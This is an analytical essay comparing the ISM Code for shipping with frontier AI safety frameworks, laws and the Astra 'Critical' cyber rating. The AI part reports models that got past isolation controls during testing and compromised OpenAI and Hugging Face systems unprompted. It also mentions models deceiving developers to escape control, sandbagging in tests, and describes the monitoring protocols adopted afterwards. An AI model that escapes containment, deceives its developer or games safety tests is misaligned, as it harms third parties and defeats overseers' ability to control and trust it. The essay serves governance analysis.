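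| Year | Inspections | With an ISM deficiency | Share of these detained | ISM-related detentions per 1,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 31,018 | 2,329 | 24.8% | 18.6 |
| 2019 | 31,372 | 1,241 | 25.2% | 10.0 |
| 2021 | 22,732 | 792 | 26.8% | 9.3 |
| 2022 | 24,894 | 909 | 36.2% | 13.2 |
| 2023 | 30,887 | 1,190 | 37.6% | 14.5 |

Most companies may have learned to run their safety management systems, leaving the remaining failures concentrated on a few bad ships. It is also possible that inspectors now cite the Code only when a ship is bad enough to detain, and record lesser problems as ordinary defects.

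Detentions of all kinds fell by 30% between 2013 and 2019 while the number of inspections hardly changed, which suggests that ships were in better condition. But they had not become twice as good by 2023, when inspectors found deficiencies in about 18,800 inspections, roughly the same number as in 2013.

The rise in the detention share looks more like the result of a change in the inspectors' behaviour. The share was stable until 2021 and then rose by more than nine percentage points in one year. In 2022 inspectors also used a code for "multiple elements" of the ISM Code for the first time and almost stopped using the one for "other". By 2023 they were recording exactly one ISM deficiency for each ship that had any, compared with an average of 1.3 in 2013. They had also become more willing to detain ships in general.

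ABS's *Brief* (2026), the classification society's summary of an IMO meeting that July, describes a rise from 725 to 1,334 between 2022 and 2023 as a near doubling of maintenance detentions, but in the panel's table these are the totals for all detentions. Inspectors also carried out 24% more inspections in 2023, so the detention rate rose by about half.

Only 39% of detentions from 2013 to 2023 involved an ISM deficiency, but companies complained that inspectors blame the ISM Code for everything, and one representative claimed that every detention is recorded as a failure to implement it. The complaint has some basis, because inspectors have no agreed way to decide when a fault such as a broken pump is also a management failure.

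### What people praised and what they complained about

Most of the groups interviewed thought the Code had made shipping safer. They liked its flexibility and said communication between ships and offices had improved. One participant was pleased that "finally someone visits and audits the managers of the vessels". Nine seafarers praised the Code even though the question asked only about its faults.

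The complaints about paperwork and blame were much like those Anderson and Bhattacharya had heard many years earlier. One seafarer described a 29-page form for familiarizing new crew members with the ship. Another said that before an audit, the office went through months of safety meetings within minutes of each other. An interviewee from a shipping company said that after a near miss, managers ashore still have to show what they have added to the system or the checklist.

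People were also unhappy with the audits. Auditors often rushed, combined several kinds of inspection in one visit and did not ask to see a drill. Some had continued to audit ships remotely after the pandemic, which most groups thought wrong. Nearly all the groups saw a risk that recognized organizations would be lenient with paying clients. The panel thought it better for one organization to survey the ship and another to audit its safety management. One flag state has allowed this for 20 years and considers it effective. Using separate organizations would remove only part of the conflict of interest, because the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

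Newer complaints concerned who runs the ship. The company responsible under the Code is often a hired manager. The owner may still control the budget, so the manager can be responsible for a repair it cannot pay for. Managers in turn contract out crewing and maintenance. A flag state official said auditors sometimes could not complete a company audit because the safety manager had no access to the technical files or crew records.

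The strongest criticism was about crew numbers. Each flag state issues a document that sets the minimum safe crew for a ship, and every group said these minimums were often too low. Several interviewees accused flag states of competing for owners by accepting smaller crews. The companies said they carried more people than the minimum, and one doubted that any ship in the world sailed with only the minimum. But a port inspection official said that every company now sailed with only the minimum. The panel had no crew counts to settle the disagreement.

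It did cite a comparison of rest records by Bhatia and colleagues (2024). In a special campaign of port inspections, at least 90% of ships appeared to comply with the rules on working hours and rest. In a survey of 4,860 seafarers, between 11.7% and 16.1% reported compliance. Falsified records are a likelier explanation for such a gap than the survey's sample, which may have over-represented tired seafarers.

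### Six recommendations and a dispute over prescription

The panel made six recommendations, with dozens of proposals under them. The table also gives IMO's response up to July 2026, drawn from ABS and from IMO's *MSC 110th session*, a summary of the Maritime Safety Committee's decisions in June 2025.

| Recommendation | Main proposals | IMO's response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revise the guidelines for governments and companies | Involve crews in writing procedures; audit ships on board and watch a drill; set time frames for audits; supervise recognized organizations more closely | Revision under way, due in 2028 |
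| 2. Revise the guidelines for port inspectors | Record ISM deficiencies consistently; help inspectors judge whether a crew is large enough | Update agreed; separate guidance on machinery and maintenance in draft |
| 3. Amend the Code | Require companies to manage the risks of change; protect masters who report breaches; create a complaints procedure; oblige owners to provide resources | No amendment; several of these subjects under discussion for the guidelines |
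| 4. Review the rules on crewing and rest together | Base crew size on a risk assessment | Analysis of existing rules planned for 2026–2027 |
| 5. Develop training guidance on non-technical skills | Cover decision-making, open reporting, incident analysis and fatigue | No separate project in the June 2025 summary |
| 6. Share safety lessons more widely | Publish accident findings in a usable form; hold regular workshops | 63 lessons from accidents approved for publication |

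Some company representatives opposed changing the Code itself. One feared that reopening it would tempt governments to add prescriptive elements on risk identification and procedures, whereas the existing approach had encouraged companies to take ownership of their risks. Another considered the requirement to assess all identified risks the best clause in the Code, because it puts the responsibility on companies, and thought more prescription would cancel it out. The worry is reasonable, because a company that receives an official list of hazards may not look beyond it.

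Other participants thought the Code's openness mainly helped bad operators. A recognized organization called it a "double-edged sword", useful to a good company and easy for a poor one to satisfy. Another said no organization could lengthen its audits alone, because competitors would take advantage, and asked IMO to set a standard for audit time. A flag state official wanted stricter guidelines on crew size because governments were interpreting the existing ones to suit themselves.

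These views conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides mostly want to prescribe different things. A rule that an auditor must spend two days on a ship and watch a drill leaves the company free to decide how to control its risks. So does a firm minimum crew size, which stops owners from saving money by understaffing ships. In both cases competition pushes standards down, and a common rule would protect those who want to do better. Prescribing the risk assessment itself is harder to defend, because only the company knows the ship and its trade well enough to do it properly.

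The panel's remedies could also make the paperwork worse. The panel criticized bulky systems and wanted procedures that crews could use, but it proposed performance indicators, a formal process for managing change, risk assessments for crewing and more guidance on internal audits. Each of these can easily create another form to fill in. Involving crews in writing procedures, as the panel recommended, is probably the best safeguard, since they are the people most likely to object to long forms.

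### The Dali

The container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six highway workers. *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the first blackout to one loose wire. A label on the wire had prevented it from going all the way into its terminal, according to *Single Loose Wire Caused Dali's Catastrophic Bridge Strike, NTSB Concludes* (Schuler, 2025). When the connection failed, a circuit breaker opened and the ship lost propulsion and steering.

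The crew responded quickly and restored power, but it failed again. They had been supplying the generators with fuel through a flushing pump, which was meant for cleaning the fuel lines. Unlike the normal fuel pumps, it did not restart by itself after a blackout, so the generators lost their fuel supply. The ship had also lost power twice in port about ten hours before the accident, once because the same pump had shut off. Good Morning America reported from the NTSB's hearing that investigators considered the oversight by Synergy, the ship's manager, inadequate because it had not stopped the crew from using the pump this way.

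Like the weak locks on the Estonia, the loose wire was a hidden physical fault that an audit of procedures would be very unlikely to reveal. Better inspection of electrical connections might have found it, and such inspection depends on the shipyard and the classification society as well as the manager. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) therefore makes recommendations to the shipbuilder, the maker of the electrical component and the classification society ClassNK, as well as to Synergy.

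The crew's use of the pump was a failure of safety management. They had given up a protection the designers had built into the ship, and the company either did not know or did not object. Maintenance records could be in perfect order while this went on, so an auditor would have had to stand in the engine room and ask which pump was running and what would happen to it in a blackout. Synergy had only ten hours to learn from the blackouts in port, so it needed to find out about the pump much earlier, from its own visits to the ship.

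The IMO panel's proposal on managing change applies well to this case. If Synergy had required engineers to get approval before using equipment for a new purpose, someone ashore would probably have asked about the automatic restart. But the requirement works only if the crew regard what they are doing as a change, and once a workaround is routine, new engineers learn it as the normal way to run the ship.

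It is less certain that a proper fuel pump would have saved the bridge, because the ship had already lost propulsion close to the bridge before the second blackout, and the pump played no part in the first.

The NTSB also asked the US Coast Guard to propose that IMO revise the ISM Code and its guidelines to fully incorporate four elements that aviation regulators use for safety management systems: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. The Code already requires a written policy and regular audits but covers risk management in a single clause, so the biggest change would probably be to risk management.

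### Revising the guidelines but not the Code

In June 2025, five months before the NTSB announced its findings, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee had chosen a narrower course, agreeing to revise the guidelines for governments and companies on implementing the Code. IMO gave the work until 2028 and expanded it to cover preventing violence and harassment on ships, including sexual harassment and bullying. Companies would have policies for preventing, reporting and responding to such cases, and for protecting victims from retaliation.

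The detailed work began at a sub-committee meeting in July 2026. ABS explains that "The ISM Code itself is not being amended", although it headed its account of the decision "ISM Code overhaul launched". Subjects under discussion include practical documentation, the role of the designated person, digital safety management systems, and letting masters report breaches to the authorities. The sub-committee also agreed to examine, before its next meeting, what the Dali accident implies for the guidelines, according to DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026).

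ABS and DNV disagree about the timetable. ABS says a correspondence group will develop draft amendments for the sub-committee's meeting in the summer of 2027. DNV says the group will only report to that meeting, and the sub-committee will consider the draft amendments at the next one. DNV's version fits the 2028 deadline better, because the sub-committee seems to meet every summer and would hardly need the extra year if the drafts were ready in 2027. The group's report may well contain some early text, which would explain ABS's date. No draft of the guidelines was due by the Maritime Safety Committee's session in December 2026, which had other proposals from the July meeting to consider, on fires in self-unloading bulk carriers and on inflatable lifejackets.

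The guidelines for governments may take longer to adopt than the 2028 target implies. The current guidelines are a resolution of the IMO Assembly, which meets every two years, next in December 2027 and then in 2029. Unless governments find another procedure, a text finished in 2028 would have to wait until the 2029 session. The guidelines for companies are a committee circular and do not need the Assembly's approval.

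Revising guidelines is easier than amending a mandatory code, and it avoids the general renegotiation that some companies feared. But guidelines are not directly binding. ABS expects that a "formal requirement" to manage change may be introduced, which is difficult to do through advisory guidelines. The Code requires companies to take IMO's guidelines into account, so an auditor could ask whether a company had considered the new advice. The auditor would find it much harder to record a non-conformity if the company had considered the advice and done nothing.

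The guidelines could have more effect on audits. A flag state can tell its recognized organizations to watch a drill on every ship or to spend a minimum time on board, and can withdraw their authorization if they refuse. Other governments could at any time have followed Britain in requiring a drill. New advice from IMO would give them a common standard to cite, but any government could still ignore it.

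## Safety frameworks for frontier AI compared with the shipping rules, 2023 to 2026

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier AI, write their own safety policies, known as frontier AI safety frameworks. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one. No government required such a policy until 2025. In a framework, the developer names the severe harms its models might cause and decides how capable a model must be before each harm becomes plausible. It then tests its models against those thresholds and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches one. Like a shipping company's safety management system, a framework sets out how the company handles risk.

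### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harms: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical category if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory tools and no human help.

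Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, because attackers may find ways around refusals. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. If the model has reached High, they also write a report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group recommends whether to release the model, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not worked out what those should be when it wrote the framework in April 2025, so it promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had.

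Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its AI laboratory Google DeepMind uses, has similar thresholds. Google also sets an alert threshold below each of the most serious levels, since a model may improve between tests. If a model reaches one of those most serious levels, staff must support its release with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google judges this partly by what is already available, so it may count a release as adding little risk if another company has released an equally capable model with few safeguards.

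Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. One of its thresholds is AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic would consider a model past it if, among other signs, AI had doubled the pace of progress. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally made training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one and make training 81 times as effective. Anthropic recommends that any developer at that point make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. The company promises security projects, close monitoring of its internal development, tests of how its models behave, and a public Risk Report every three to six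 months.

The thresholds in AI safety frameworks resemble the functional requirements in IMO's goal-based standards for ship structures. But in shipping, governments, classification societies and auditors divide the work of setting goals, writing detailed rules and checking those rules, while an AI developer does all three itself.

### From a promise in Seoul to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, counted four published frameworks later that year. METR's list, which dates from after the deadline, has twelve companies with published frameworks. If it was complete, at least four of the sixteen companies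 had missed the deadline, and nobody could penalize them for it.

The European Union's AI Act imposed the first legal duties in August 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they do so by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

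American states followed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules.

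Requiring a company to follow its own policy gives that policy legal force, much as the ISM Code does when an auditor records a non-conformity with a company's own manual. It also gives the company a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It is OpenAI's official framework in California and summarizes the one it keeps under the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy. Both define the highest level of cyber ability in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework attaches a duty to halt development. Under the legal document, OpenAI may not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. If OpenAI ignored its public promise to halt, California might still argue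 that the promise was misleading, but that would be harder to prove than a breach of the official framework. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

The law can also add to a company's framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). It said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. The EU code requires developers to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. OpenAI therefore included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, though it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no measurable levels for this risk. The official list thus restored a risk that OpenAI had dropped, though so far only on paper.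 Some shipping companies had feared that more prescriptive rules would instead make companies take less responsibility for their own risks.

### Shipping and AI, point by point

The comparison in this table comes from reading the ISM Code beside the AI laws and the developers' policies, and not from earlier research.

| | Shipping under the ISM Code | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed measures | The company, under a Code that governments agreed | The developer; the laws set subjects that it must cover |
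| Who approves them | The flag state or a recognized organization, before the ship trades | The developer's own executives |
| Who audits, and who pays | The flag state or a recognized organization, usually paid by the company | Mostly reviewers the developer chooses; independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Named responsible person | Designated person ashore | Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic; an advisory group and company leaders at OpenAI |
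| Incident reporting | Crew report to the company, including hazardous situations | Developer reports to the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Main sanction | A ship without valid certificates cannot trade | Fines; in the EU, possible restriction or withdrawal of a model |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks its competitors already create.

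Anthropic's rules on the financial independence of outside reviewers are stricter than shipping's. A reviewing organization may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. In shipping, recognized organizations earn much of their income from the companies they audit. But Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the risk. Anthropic also pays for a roughly annual check of whether it followed its own procedures, which the policy limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". IMO's guidelines restrict ISM auditors in much the same way, and many auditors came to check little except paperwork.

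The Illinois audits could go further, but if developers choose and pay their auditors, the conflict of interest may be worse than in shipping. A classification society has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm, whereas an auditor of frontier AI will have perhaps a dozen possible clients and could lose a large part of its business if one left.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than a designated person ashore, who cannot stop a ship. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models and oversees the resources for carrying out the policy. But the officer also signs off the Risk Reports, so an employee who thinks a report is too optimistic is disagreeing with the person responsible for hearing complaints. Anthropic therefore lets staff report to another executive, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member.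 *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied. The ISM Code requires a company to record who is responsible for what, so an ISM auditor could have quickly settled whether such a team still existed.

The AI laws look stronger than the Code on incidents, because they require reports to a government by a deadline, but they are weaker on near misses. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that kill or injure people or in which a catastrophic risk materializes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

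An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much the California definition could leave out. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities. Nobody was hurt, so lawyers could argue about whether the definition applies. The ISM Code would plainly require a ship to report such an event to its company as a hazardous situation. OpenAI published an account of the incident, but if a law relied on voluntary disclosure, regulators would learn least from the most secretive companies.

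Shipping rules and AI safety frameworks differ most in their sanctions. A port inspector who finds a certificate missing can hold the ship that day, and the owner loses money until the matter is settled. An AI developer can release a model unless a government steps in. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which comes closest to detaining a ship, but officials have to build a case first. Governments may be able to use other laws, such as export controls, though these were not written to enforce safety frameworks.

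### When OpenAI reached its own "Critical" threshold

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that an unreleased model, Astra, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

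OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model came near Critical, but it had not done so. After the 2025 revision, a critic's forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI had sixteen months to do it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way. The Board of Trade was likewise revising its lifeboat table when the Titanic sailed.

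After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and used software to monitor all use of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. Other Astra training and testing continued under the new controls.

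The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities open at first only to a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after the first announcement.

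Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what counts as having "specified" safeguards. On a strict reading, it broke the promise, because Astra training continued while the framework still contained no Critical standard. On a more generous reading, the controls announced on 7 August were the missing specification, and work that met them could continue. The strict reading fits the text better, since the framework was plainly written on the assumption that the standard would exist before the model did. But the wording is loose enough that nobody outside the company could prove a breach, and a developer that can write the standard in the week it needs it will nearly always comply.

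Under the ISM Code, a ship with a major non-conformity needs the agreement of someone outside the company before it sails, though that outsider may be lenient. OpenAI, by contrast, made the finding, designed the correction and judged it adequate itself.

OpenAI published test results that outsiders can examine. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the company that wanted to release the model. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero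 Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched the safeguards off, so its result supports the Critical rating but does not show whether the safeguards work.

The framework still gave OpenAI a definition against which to judge Astra, and a reason to tell the public within a day of reaching a worrying conclusion. But the two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face incident, not the rating. As in shipping, an accident seems to have slowed the company more than its written procedure did.

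### What the developers missed, weakened and kept

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and described several failures in a list on its policy page (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one subject were not designed to give the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also gives more time to a company that had just missed a deadline.

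In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company applied it to a model for the first time. Anthropic called the change minor, and few employees could carry out such a theft, but the timing suggests that the company moved the standard towards what it was able to do.

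A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which separates company plans from industry recommendations (Anthropic 2026). According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

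Coglianese and Lazer's model of regulated firms helps explain this. A developer that pauses loses a great deal, and most of the benefit disappears if a rival trains the same kind of model anyway, so carrying out the plan leaves the developer worse off. Anthropic's argument may describe its situation correctly, but the company signed the Seoul commitments, and its refusal to commit alone is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds.

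The other two developers also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Google considers what other available models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If several companies reason this way, they can use each release of a risky model to justify the next. Flag states that accepted smaller crews to keep shipowners on their registers were in a similar position, and no single register could end that competition by being strict.

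Google's latest revision partly tightened its framework, adding a lower set of thresholds for less extreme risks and raising the security standard against misuse. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post in a Substack newsletter about frontier AI risk, a reviewer welcomed both changes but found the new governance section thin and thought the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

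Developers have kept some promises too. In 2025 Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It made the commitment because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached a research-automation threshold, and thought its judgements had become too subjective. It has also reported meeting two goals from the public list that version 3.0 requires.

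Most of this evidence comes from the developers. Weakened promises are fairly easy to find, because both companies publish lists of changes and an employee or reviewer can compare a new version of a framework with an old one. Poor tests and unused safeguards are much harder to see from outside, so the public record probably includes a larger share of the changes in wording than of the failures in practice.

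### Do AI's conditions favour management rules?

The ISM Code was added to an industry that was already heavily regulated. Ships had to carry lifeboats, meet structural rules and pass surveys, so a company with a useless safety management system still had to provide lifejackets. Frontier AI has very few rules of this kind, so a developer's framework may be the only document that specifies what protection a dangerous model needs.

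Shipping also has a century of accidents to learn from, yet even with thousands of casualties a year, researchers have struggled to measure what the Code achieved. AI has not caused a disaster on the scale the frameworks are meant to prevent, and no regulator would want to wait for one to collect data. Regulators will therefore have to judge frameworks by how well they work in tests and near misses.

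The hazards of frontier AI also change faster than those of shipping. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months, while IMO amended the ISM Code five times in the Code's first twenty years. Frequent revision keeps a policy current, but an auditor who visits once a year might find that the text had changed three times since the last visit.

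A model can also do harm before release, whereas a ship under construction is no danger to people in other ports. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, when OpenAI staff had reduced the safeguards used for the public to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the public safeguards would have prevented the incident. It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use involving tools. A certificate issued before release, like a ship's papers, would have come too late. Google's framework still requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, but it extends safeguards to high-risk internal uses of models that can speed up AI research.

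These differences can be used to argue for management rules. Coglianese and Lazer set out conditions for requiring firms to plan, and AI fits them better than shipping does because its technology is less stable and its results are harder to measure. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that officials have limited expertise and access to information. If a government fixed the technical safeguards in law today, many would probably be obsolete before the first inspection. AI models change much more in two years than ships did in the eighteen years it took them to outgrow the Board of Trade's lifeboat table.

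Paper compliance is harder to detect in AI than in shipping. A developer with weak tests can publish a report similar to that of a developer with a safe model. An ISM auditor who doubts a company's records can inspect its pumps, ask for a drill or read port inspectors' findings. An auditor of an AI developer has few agreed technical standards to check against and no long record of incidents, and probably understands the models less well than the people who wrote the report. Test results may also mislead both the auditor and the developer. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use, as a subject for research.

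Having so few developers helps somewhat, because a government could keep a small team inside each of a dozen companies, while a flag state cannot keep an inspector on every ship. Outsiders can also test a model directly and repeat the same test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a sinking ship. Conditions therefore favour management rules only if independent testers have the skill and access to run their own tests. Without such testers, the case for these rules is weaker than it was in shipping, because there is less to check the paperwork against.

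### Rules, principles and safety cases

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers apply them, and build regulators' expertise quickly. More specific rules should replace the principles as knowledge improves. Shipping went the other way, from detailed rules to duties on management. The proposal assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. ISM audits give some reason to doubt this, since auditors with years at sea often failed to notice when companies complied only on paper. Postponing close supervision would therefore be riskier than postponing any other part of the proposal.

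Some specific rules may be ready to become law now. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Like the door lights that SOLAS required after the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, this requirement is specific, an outsider can check it, and it addresses a failure that has already happened. A law could require similar monitoring of every developer, which would also remove the cost advantage of skipping it. The time limits and the list of models covered would need regular revision.

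Safety cases offer a middle course. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer making a safety case states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supports the argument with evidence, and defines the conditions in which the argument holds. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, so a record of having followed the framework is not enough without an explanation of why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases.

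The objective in the illustration is to keep the yearly chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. Confirming this with 95% confidence from an accident-free record alone would take about 30 million years of operation, because the chance of seeing no event in *n* years at a yearly rate *p* is roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So the claim has to rest on reasoning about what the model can do and what would stop it.

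For early models, a developer could make the fairly simple argument that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument no longer works for Astra when the risk is cyberattacks. A safety case for Astra has to show that the safeguards hold against skilled attackers and against the model's own unauthorized actions, which Buhl and colleagues expected to be much harder.

Critics of safety cases say they can give false assurance because good ones are difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. IMO's audits of structural rules give limited support to the practitioners, since a demand for justification led to a better rule on welds. But the auditors were reviewing calculations that many engineers understood. Reviewing an AI safety case would require people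 with comparable knowledge who did not work for the developer, and there are few of them.

The developers say they want more outside control. Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough, and countries would coordinate their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI has asked governments to test models before release and to support independent assessments. Both companies would benefit if their competitors had to bear the same costs, which makes the requests more believable, but they may still not welcome a regulator that could refuse a release.

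### The International Maritime Organization as a model

Comparisons with IMO in the AI governance literature concern governments more than companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its developers. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialized chips to them. The proposal borrows from IMO, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

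Under the proposal, a country that supervised its AI developers badly would lose access to markets, which addresses a weakness in shipping. IMO audits its member states but cannot close foreign ports to the ships of a state that does poorly. The closest it comes to certification is its list of countries that meet its standards for training seafarers, which Knapp and Franses tentatively linked to a fall in very serious casualties.

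Trade penalties would be harder to apply to AI than to shipping, because a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a product, whereas a port inspector can see which flag a ship flies. Controls on chips would be easier to enforce, because the most advanced ones come from few suppliers. The largest obstacle is that the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. IMO's members could put pressure on a small register that depended on access to their ports, but an AI organization would have to be willing to refuse certification to one of the two countries whose cooperation it needed most.
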